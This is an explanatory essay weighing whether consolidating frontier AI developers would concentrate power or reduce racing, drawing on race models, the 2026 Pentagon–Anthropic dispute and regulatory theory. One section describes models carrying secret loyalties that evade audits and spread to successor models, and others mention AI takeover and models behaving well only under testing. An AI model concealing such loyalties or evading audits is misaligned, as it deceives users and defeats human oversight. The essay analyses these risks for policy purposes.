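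If the five best-resourced American developers merged, one management would direct all their computing power. At the end of 2025, they together used about three and a half times as much as OpenAI, the largest of them, used alone. The same management would also employ the former rivals' experts, who could no longer expose its wrongdoing from outside.

A sole project could keep its best model to itself for a year without losing customers to a competitor. Hadshar and Davidson think this loss of access could be serious, because future AI may let people do far more than they can today. A newspaper or an opposition party with only weak AI would struggle to scrutinise a project with much stronger AI. A sole project would also face no rival offering better proof that its models served their users rather than their makers.

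The last part of the argument is that the government's attention is limited. There is only one president, and senior officials can work much more closely with one project than with six. Closer ties would give the project access to the state's other resources. They would also make the project and the government less independent of each other, so the two would begin to act as a single centre of power.

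Good design could offset some of this. The project might train the models but leave many other companies to adapt and sell them, and a law could bar it from lobbying or buying media companies. But Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring such rules once it became very powerful.

### How sure they are

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad", but they are more confident that the question is hard than that their answer is right. They call their work a rough research note and say readers should not be very confident that centralisation would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the choice between one project and several.

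They list several ways they could be wrong. For example, only a single project might be able to protect its models from theft, or regulation might fail to restrain competing companies. Much also depends on the likelihood of AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power themselves. They put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, but say many people put it higher.

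Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth. Someone who puts that risk at 10% would expect a reduction of two percentage points, which a small rise in the risk of dictatorship would cancel. Someone who puts it at 50% would expect a reduction of ten points. These two people could disagree about whether to merge even if they agreed about how a merger would affect the concentration of power.

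### Good intentions and unchecked power

Some objections to a single project would apply even if decent people ran it. *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares such a project to the ring in Tolkien's novels, which gives its owner enormous power and corrupts those who try to use it for good. If one organisation could overpower everyone else, they would all depend on its goodwill. That would be objectionable in itself, much as slavery is wrong even when the master is kind.

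The essay also offers an explanation of why power corrupts. Most people behave well partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone powerful enough can ignore these incentives, and hears less criticism because subordinates are afraid to speak up. People who want power for its own sake are also more likely to seek powerful positions. Several projects of similar strength could still reward and punish one another for their behavior, provided they did not collude.

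Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the essay one-sided and accepts that a single project might still be the best option available. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on general observations about people and institutions, so it cannot be used to estimate how much worse one project would be than three.

### Exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how a group with an advantage in AI could use it to take control of a state. It considers future systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. If many groups had such systems, they could keep one another in check. But a few people might have abilities that nobody else could match, a danger the report calls exclusive access.

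Power could become concentrated if the gap between projects widens. Rising costs or a government merger could leave fewer projects, or one could pull ahead once its AI was doing the research. The leader would probably keep its AI's most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, to itself for good safety reasons, and release the rest late. Developers already use new models internally for months before the public gets them. A three-month delay is modest at today's pace, but if AI made research ten times faster, three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years do now.

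Access to the best models can also narrow inside the leading project. When the report appeared, many employees of AI companies could use versions of the models with few safeguards. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict these versions, but a chief executive could demand an exemption, as could a president on grounds of national security. If AI takes over the research, most human researchers will no longer need access, and few may be left to notice what their employer is doing. A country with four frontier projects could therefore still have only a dozen people with full use of the best models.

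### Why hidden loyalties are hard to find

A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency in a model to serve a particular person while appearing to serve its users. Building one into a major model would currently take a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice. But an executive with a workforce of obedient AI researchers could have it done without telling any human. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into each new generation of models, including one that eventually runs equipment bought by the armed forces.

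Auditors can look for a secret loyalty by testing the model in many situations and by examining its internal workings and training data. But a well-made secret loyalty would stay hidden during tests, so auditors need tools about as good as those used to hide it. They can use a second developer's AI if it is equally capable, but if only the suspect project has such AI, they must either work with weaker tools or ask the project's own models for help, and those models might share the loyalty and conceal it. A sole project could become both the main supplier of military AI and the only organisation skilled enough to inspect it.

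Forethought advises armed forces to develop their systems with AI from several independent projects, so that a secret loyalty planted by one supplier would reach only some of the weapons. This would not fully protect against a coup, because past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

### When a second project does not help

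The coup report considers a single project significantly riskier than several equally capable companies, but still describes a serious risk with several. Having several would do little to reduce the risk in at least three situations.

One company might pull so far ahead that power becomes concentrated without a merger. Keeping its rivals legally separate would then do little to keep power spread out. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of older models, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This rule would have to be in force before the gap opened, since a company with an overwhelming lead might be able to defy it.

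Several companies might also answer to the same politician. Buying from several suppliers protects an army against AI systems that are secretly loyal to one company's chief executive. But if every supplier openly trains its systems to obey the president, the president could give all of them the same unlawful order, and having several suppliers would offer no protection. The number of developers would then matter less than whether their systems would refuse the order.

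Finally, a second project can only react to what it knows about. Its staff have the skill and a motive to investigate a rival, and they can test the rival's public models, but they normally can't see its internal models, training data or code unless someone else gives them access. Even if they found evidence of a secret loyalty, they would still have to convince a court or a legislature, which could take months. The most useful time to act might have been years earlier, before the loyalty had spread to other systems.

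### When one developer refuses

Having more developers makes it easier to expose an abuse and harder to prevent one by refusing to take part. One developer can expose an abuse while all the others stay silent. But a government that one developer has refused can ask another, which is known here as the substitution problem. If each of *n* developers would independently refuse an improper request with probability *q*, the government goes away empty-handed only if they all refuse:

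P(all refuse) = *q*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.5, that chance is 50% for one developer, 25% for two and about 6% for four.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is a real example, although they disagreed about whether the Pentagon's request was improper. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit all lawful uses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude or block a forbidden use.

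On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days to provide Claude without the limits, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the government might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with it.

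### How Anthropic's rivals responded

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. It said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and that its red lines also ruled out use for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons. If the contract enforced those limits, the Pentagon had changed suppliers without getting the freedom it wanted. But Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Decoder pointed out that the phrase "all lawful use" left plenty of room for interpretation. Limits that depend on what is lawful can also change if the law changes.

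In May the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, listed eight companies that would supply AI for classified networks (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). They included three frontier developers, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The models were for "lawful operational use", according to a DW report from when the list had seven companies. The Pentagon planned to use them partly to help its forces make decisions, according to a Senate letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

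The Next Web's *Seven AI companies signed the Pentagon's terms* interpreted the message as being that any AI company that limits military use will lose its place to one that does not. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic's contracts, but the government did not find the company entirely replaceable. Trump's order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. A government can easily change suppliers when their models are about equally good, but it has a harder choice when the developer it has banned is ahead in something it needs.

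Some of the rivals' employees and customers took Anthropic's side. According to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting the company in a personal capacity. Users pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Under this pressure, OpenAI published details of its contract, and its chief executive answered questions from the public. If there had been only one developer, the government could not have punished Anthropic by switching to OpenAI, and users could not have punished OpenAI by switching to Anthropic.

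The courts have not settled how far a government may punish a developer for refusing. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. A month later an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and in late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree. Even the California ruling left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another developer.

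### Would a sole developer's veto be better?

If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer, its refusal would have left the Pentagon with no frontier model on acceptable terms. The government would then have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply, and Hegseth had already mentioned a law for doing so. A sole developer's ability to refuse would therefore depend on the courts' willingness to protect it. It would also depend on managers who were prepared to refuse, and a project owned or run by the government would be unlikely to have such managers.

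Such a veto would also be a kind of unchecked power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, though the California court found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage limits. A sole developer could go further and withhold its models until an elected government gave it tax breaks or dropped an investigation. If there are several developers, the government can turn to another one, which protects it from that kind of pressure but also weakens a justified refusal.

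A legislature could avoid this trade-off by writing the most important limits into law. If a statute banned a particular use of AI, the ban would apply whichever supplier the Pentagon chose, and no company would win a contract by allowing a use that its rivals refused. This would work only if the courts enforced the statute against the government and someone could find out when officials broke it.

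### Why the last rival matters most

Going from two developers to one would probably matter more than going from six to five. In the table, each developer independently has a 30% chance of exposing an abuse, as in the earlier illustration, and a 50% chance of refusing an improper request. These numbers are again invented.

| Number of developers | Chance that at least one exposes an abuse | Chance that all refuse a request |
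|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | Falls from 88% to 83% | Rises from 2% to 3% |
| 3 to 2 | Falls from 66% to 51% | Rises from 13% to 25% |
| 2 to 1 | Falls from 51% to 30% | Rises from 25% to 50% |

The merger that leaves only one developer does the most to reduce the chance that abuse is exposed, but it also does the most to strengthen a developer's refusal to cooperate. Which effect matters more depends on who is likely to commit the abuse. A sole developer that was willing and able to refuse could be valuable if a government made improper demands of private companies. Its power to refuse would not help if the developer committed the abuse itself or together with a government.

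The table also leaves out options that exist only while there are at least two developers. With two, an auditor can use one company's AI to examine the other's, an army can split its purchases between them, and a researcher who resigns in protest can still work at the frontier. Having five developers makes these things easier, but two are enough to make them possible. A merger that leaves one project may also be harder to reverse than one that leaves five, because the founders of a new rival would have to recruit from that single project and might also have to defy a law that gave it a monopoly.

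Losing a sixth developer can still matter more than one would expect from the table when that developer is unusually independent. If Anthropic had merged with a more compliant rival in 2025, the number of developers would have fallen by only one. But by Hegseth's account, no other supplier had raised Anthropic's concerns, so the Pentagon might have met no refusal.

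## Whether fewer competitors race less

A developer with fewer rivals has less reason to hurry, so a merger that weakened the checks on its power might also make it more careful. Most mathematical models of AI races support this for the final merger, which leaves a developer with no rival, but their results differ on whether two rivals are safer than five.

### A race in which safety costs speed

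Much of this work responds to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

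The maximum, µ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions. If µ is 10, differences in ability can be worth up to ten points.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is:

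P(disaster) = 1 − µ/(*en*)

If µ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

### One case worked through

If two bitter rivals race with *e* = 1 and µ = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. Neither would gain by cutting safety further. If one team cut its safety by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01/1.5, or 0.67 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.75 more to it than losing, so its expected payoff would rise by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut would make a disaster 1 percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.005.

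With five teams, the same cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by just as much. However, each team would have won only a fifth of the time anyway, so its loss from the cut falls to 0.002. All five keep cutting until their safety level reaches 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

The results change when the teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the best team wins and needs only enough speed to discourage the second-best. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is the capability gap between the two. The table gives the chance of disaster when *e* = 1.

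| What each team knows | µ = 1.5, two teams | µ = 1.5, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 50% | 75% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, the danger rises because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the teams in a two-team race. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and ability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams would usually help and that splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

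When the teams know nothing, the enmity between them (*e*) and their number (*n*) affect the danger only through their product. Halving the enmity therefore reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the number of teams. A merger that produced fewer but more hostile teams could leave the danger unchanged or increase it.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, even the smallest lead decides the race, and only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) relaxes both assumptions for two competitors. When small leads matter less, the race is usually safer. Letting competitors see each other's capability can then reduce the danger, because they may find that one is too far ahead for racing to be worthwhile. But the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's system can also cause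 a disaster, because losers tend to cut more corners on safety and each competitor relies partly on the other to be careful.

The original model also has no customers who prefer safe products and no regulator, and each team makes its safety choice only once. Its definition of disaster excludes power concentration. If the winner used a working AI to take over a country, the result in the model would be a success for the winner and a loss of *e* for everyone else. The model can therefore show how a merger might reduce accidents, but not whether that would be worth the added concentration of power.

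### Later models of the number of developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger fraction on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win.

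The effect of extra money changes at the same number of firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them, because they can afford both safety and speed. A government project that put safety first could also make private firms more cautious, in which case adding a developer would reduce the danger.

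*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs racing from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. A lab that moves faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but all the labs share the extra danger. Slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn. Gan set the model so that three racing labs had a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project scenario, then varied the number of labs.

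| Racing labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 75% (chosen in advance) |
| 4 or 5 | 81% |

The figure for one lab follows from Gan's formula, because a lab with no rivals would choose the same pace as several labs under a common rule. Removing the last rival lowers the risk by far the most. The percentages depend on the risk Gan assumed for three racing labs, so they are not forecasts. When Gan assumed 25% instead, a common rule lowered the risk to about 4%.

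Gan's result depends heavily on how much researchers learn about safety by waiting. If they learned nothing, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even a lone lab would not slow down. Some people who favour racing believe something close to this. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes their view that safety research depends on having more capable systems to study and to use as researchers. The more this is true, the less a merger would improve safety by slowing development.

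Different assumptions can reverse the effect of adding a third developer. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology, and the chance of catastrophe depends on whoever restricts it least. A single developer is again the safest, but two are the most reckless. With more competitors, loosening the restrictions slightly is less likely to decide who wins, so each has less reason to do it. This holds when the prize for winning is fairly small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, three competitors become more reckless than two once the prize exceeds that harm. Polborn also co-wrote the model of scarce resources, and the two results differ because the models make different assumptions.

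Two competing firms need not race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyze two firms that can change their development speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. The danger grows as the leading firm gets further ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high the leader stops and waits for safety to catch up, because a disaster would end its own profits too. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible. A delay between building a model and revealing it, such as the months in which developers use a new model only internally, makes restraint harder because a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival responds.

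Competition can even make firms release too little. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), two firms choose between releasing a product now and testing it first. Releasing early wins customers, which can start a race, especially if the products are similar. But releasing early also shows the other firm whether the technology is safe, so each may wait for the other to go first.

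### Experiments with people and AI models

Experiments so far offer more evidence about the effect of falling behind than about the effect of the number of competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies in a race of unknown length. In each round, both players chose between slower, safe development and faster, unsafe development. Players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they need confirming.

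In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play versions of this game with two to five companies. A safe choice moved a company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half. The leader at the end won 100 points but could lose everything, and this risk rose with its share of unsafe choices. Adding companies had no consistent effect across the AI models. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their payoffs, so the results are weak evidence about how real companies would behave.

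### Competing to be safer

Rivals can also push one another to be more careful. Hadshar and Davidson point out that developers may examine a competitor's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A merger would remove these incentives along with the pressure to hurry.

How much competition improves safety depends on which failures customers can see. A business will soon notice if a model gives its staff wrong answers. It is much less likely to notice a flaw that appears once in a million conversations, or that a model behaves well only while someone is testing it. Competition should therefore reduce everyday failures more than rare, disastrous ones, unless outside testers can find and publicise the rare ones. Published safety research can help prevent rare disasters, but it also helps competitors, so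 a company has less reason to pay for it than for research it can keep to itself.

### Signs of both effects in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from planned products to the company's response. This is good evidence that a rival's progress makes a developer hurry, but not that OpenAI cut its safety work. Safety was more directly involved in 2024, when OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. Competition may have been the reason, but a company can also neglect safety research because it doubts the research's value or wants to save money.

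In September 2026, Altman and other company leaders supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower progress. We would expect this if each company felt trapped in a race. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals. But Fudenberg and Koh note that critics offered another explanation, that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

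There was also evidence of restraint. The gap between the leading developers was small throughout the year, and the 2013 model predicts almost no precautions when capabilities are public and the gap is near zero. Yet Anthropic limited its Mythos model to defensive cybersecurity work. The 2013 model exaggerates how much caution real developers will give up to win.

Customers also sometimes rewarded restraint, as when users backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. But that dispute was about how the government might use AI, and customers may care less about technical safety, which is harder to judge.

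These episodes show that rivalry affects what developers do, but they can't show which effect is larger. A more informative study would compare how long developers test their models when a rival is close behind and when they are well ahead. Outsiders would need internal records to do that properly.

### Why one Western project might still race with China

If the United States had a large lead over China, it could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. Combining the American developers' computing power might create such a lead. Hadshar and Davidson therefore accept that speeding up early could reduce racing later.

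But a single project might not get further ahead of China. It would probably be more bureaucratic, and having fewer independent teams might reduce innovation. China might also merge its own developers, perhaps faster and more efficiently than the US, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. One project would probably be harder to steal from than several, but China would have more reason to try, and if it stole the model weights, the American lead could disappear almost immediately.

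Even a larger lead might not make the merged project more cautious. If a president had justified the merger by promising to beat China, pausing halfway would be politically difficult. Hadshar and Davidson say the overall effect is unclear, but their best guess is that centralisation would intensify the race.

In the 2013 model, a merger can fail to reduce the danger if it makes the remaining rivals care much more about winning. As an invented example, suppose that five American developers and one Chinese developer compete with an enmity of 0.3, that µ is 1.5, and that nobody knows anyone's capability. The product *en* is 1.8, and the chance of disaster is 17%. If the Americans merged and enmity stayed the same, *en* would fall to 0.6 and both projects would choose complete safety. But if the merger turned commercial competition into a national contest and raised enmity to 1, *en* would be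 2 and the chance of disaster would be 25%.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the case for a national race to argue against racing. People who want the United States to race usually believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

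If winning the AI race would give a country a decisive military advantage, the race itself would be extremely dangerous. China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. A system able to defeat a major power's armed forces would also threaten its own country's survival if it escaped control. It would have to improve very quickly to give a decisive advantage, and control is probably hardest during rapid improvement. Even if the system stayed under control, the people directing it could use its power at home against courts and elections.

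Hadshar and Davidson expect a country with a large lead to feel less pressure to hurry. But Katzke and Futerman think a rival that expects to lose has more reason to start a war than one that still hopes to win. A large US lead could therefore ease the pressure on the United States while giving China more reason to start a war.

Supporters and critics of racing disagree partly about what each country would prefer. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better for each country whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think this is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In the table, the first two columns of payoffs come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of the case for racing. The last column is an invented alternative in which racing while the other country holds back is more dangerous.

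| What the other country does | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing, prisoner's dilemma | Payoff from racing, trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the trust dilemma, a country should race only if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to race. That threshold is low, so mutual restraint would be fragile. An American national project could easily raise China's estimate above 20%, even if the project's managers meant to be careful.

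Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, but for partly different reasons. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate all the others. They accept that racing might be justified against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country can influence its opponent through cooperation and deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make such influence harder by encouraging secrecy and discouraging joint work on safety.

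Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is less convincing now that the companies building the strongest models also serve ordinary customers. Inspectors might need to know what a data centre is computing as well as where it is. Their argument is also about racing rather than merging. A government could merge its developers to slow them down, but it would have to persuade China that this was its purpose.

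### Racing inside one project and slowing several by law

A single project could still contain teams that competed for computing power, promotion or credit, much as the two American nuclear weapons laboratories competed under one government. These teams would probably be less hostile to each other than separate companies, because they would share the project's success. Their common manager could also order all of them to stop, but that would help only if the manager heard about problems, which a team in a hurry might hide.

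Regulation could reduce racing without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson think it is fairly feasible to limit the bad effects of racing among Western companies, which is one reason they see less benefit in centralisation. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race among many teams and finds that larger groups need regulation in more situations, because it is more likely that at least one team will ignore safety and win.

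The kind of rule matters a great deal in Gan's model. For three labs with a 75% chance of catastrophe, the options compare as follows.

| Change | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| A common rule slows every lab, by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule slows every lab as much as is best for them jointly | 6% |

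When labs are required to do more safety work, they respond by racing faster, which offsets some of the benefit. The strictest rule is as effective as merging all three labs, and it keeps them separate so they can still check one another. But it lengthens development from 18 months to 69 and leaves almost no computing power for capability research. That would be hard to sustain if foreign developers did not follow the same rule. A regulator would also have to monitor how each lab used its chips, because a lab that secretly did more research would improve its chance of winning.

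## Whether fewer developers are easier to oversee or easier to capture

A rule that slows every developer works only if someone can check that each one obeys it. A regulator would probably find this easier with fewer developers to watch. But a regulator can be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. A few large firms can often capture a regulator more easily than many small ones can.

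### What inspectors gain

Suppose a regulator has 60 inspectors, and it takes ten just to learn a developer's code, staff and data centres well enough to notice anything odd. Six developers would occupy all 60 inspectors, while a single developer would leave 50 free to investigate. This example overstates the gain from consolidation, because a developer formed from six others would be larger and harder to learn. The merger would save inspectors' time only if it got rid of duplicate systems.

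Fewer developers also mean fewer places where a failure can start. If each of six developers had a 1% chance a year of losing its weights to thieves, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. A single developer with the same defences would face a 1% chance. But it would be a more tempting target, and if its risk rose to 5.9%, merging the six would not have reduced the chance of theft.

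Banking offers some evidence. *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2006) studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were less likely where the largest banks held more of the assets. Canada fits this pattern, since its few large banks answered to one strong regulator and came through 2008 without a failure. But large banks also spread their lending more widely, so easier supervision may not explain the lower risk. The same study linked policies that restrict competition to more crises, which is a reason to worry about protecting a sole developer by law.

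### Judging a developer by its peers

A regulator rarely knows how well a firm could perform if it tried harder. Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) offers a solution for local monopolies such as utilities, which is to judge each firm by the others. The regulator sets the price that firm *i* may charge equal to the average cost of the other firms:

pᵢ = (sum of the other firms' costs) / (n − 1)

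Suppose other firms' average cost is $10 a unit and the firm sells 1,000 units. It receives $10 a unit whatever its own costs are. If it cuts its cost from $10 to $9, it keeps the $1,000 it saves, so it will make the cut whenever doing so costs less than $1,000. If the regulator had based the price on the firm's own costs, the price would have fallen too and the firm would have gained nothing. With only one firm, the regulator has no other firms' costs to use as a yardstick.

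The idea also applies to safety. Suppose a developer reports 40 serious incidents in a year. From that number alone, the regulator can't tell whether the developer was careless or that generation of models is hard to control. If three similar developers report about ten each, carelessness becomes the more likely explanation.

Luck also affects these counts. If it typically moves each count by σ, then with n developers the typical error in comparing one developer with the average of the rest is σ√(n/(n − 1)). That is 1.10σ with six developers, 1.22σ with three and 1.41σ with two. Going from six to three therefore raises the error by only about 12%, while going from two to one makes the comparison impossible because there is no other developer left.

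British law already gives some protection to a regulator's ability to compare companies. When large water companies in England and Wales want to merge, the competition authority must consider whether the merger would harm the water regulator's ability to do so.

Yardstick comparisons can fail if firms collude to make one another look good, as Shleifer recognised. Comparisons also can't reveal a fault that every developer shares, such as too little testing.

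Evaluators already compare AI developers to some extent. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, describes a single assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

Rivals can also find one another's faults directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. There is also a precedent for testing without agreement. Researchers at Google's Project Zero look for security flaws in other companies' software and normally publish them after 90 days, whether or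 not the company has fixed them.

### Threatening a firm the state needs

A regulator's last resort is to close a firm, and a government will hesitate to do that to a firm it depends on. Accounting provides an example. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after its conviction in the Enron scandal, which left four large firms to audit most big companies. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors accepted a $456 million settlement instead of putting the firm on trial, and many observers thought they did so because they feared leaving only three large firms.

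A government with several frontier developers could close one and move its own work to another. The move might still be painful, as the US government found when it tried to give up Anthropic's models. If the government had only one developer, closing it would mean doing without new frontier models while China kept building them. The developer would know this and could safely ignore a threat to close it.

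The government could still use smaller penalties, such as fines or the prosecution of individual managers. If it owned the project, it could also replace the managers and keep the project running, so the problem is worst with a private monopoly. But under public ownership, officials would be inspecting their own government's work.

### Why a few large firms organise easily

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule can keep out new competitors or hold prices up. In his account, politicians supply such rules in return for votes and money. Stigler tested the idea on American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s and found that states where more farmers owned trucks tended to allow heavier loads.

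Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups are better than others at getting what they want. Suppose a weaker safety rule would be worth $1 billion to AI developers and the lobbying campaign would cost $200 million. With ten equal developers, each would gain $100 million, so none would pay for the campaign by itself, and each would hope the others paid. With four, each would gain $250 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign.

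Now suppose the weaker rule would cost 300 million members of the public $5 each. Their total loss would be $1.5 billion, more than the developers' gain, but hardly anyone would fight over $5. Large groups do sometimes organise, as Stigler's farmers did, particularly when they already have associations and each member has a lot at stake.

Olson assumes that the firms want the same rule, but AI developers often want different ones. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI asked the state to let developers comply by following federal or European rules. Legislators could therefore hear from experts who disagreed about the bill. A merger would make lobbying easier to organise and would also remove one side of such arguments.

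### Evidence from mergers, weapons and banks

*Political Power and Market Power*, by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, is the most direct test of whether consolidation increases political activity. They matched American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with spending on lobbying and campaign contributions. They followed companies before and after they merged, and also used a shift-share design, which relies on wider merger trends to reduce the chance that something peculiar to one company explains the result. Both methods showed large, lasting increases in lobbying after mergers. Trade associations also lobbied more. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

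This makes it likely that a merged AI developer would lobby more than its parts did. More lobbying wouldn't necessarily mean more influence, since a company may lobby harder because officials are resisting it. Most of the mergers also left rivals in the industry, so the results are weak evidence about a merger that leaves none.

American weapons makers come closer to that extreme. In 1993 the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, warned executives at a dinner that the shrinking military budget couldn't support them all. A wave of mergers followed. The Pentagon's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to five between the 1990s and 2022, and that the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to three.

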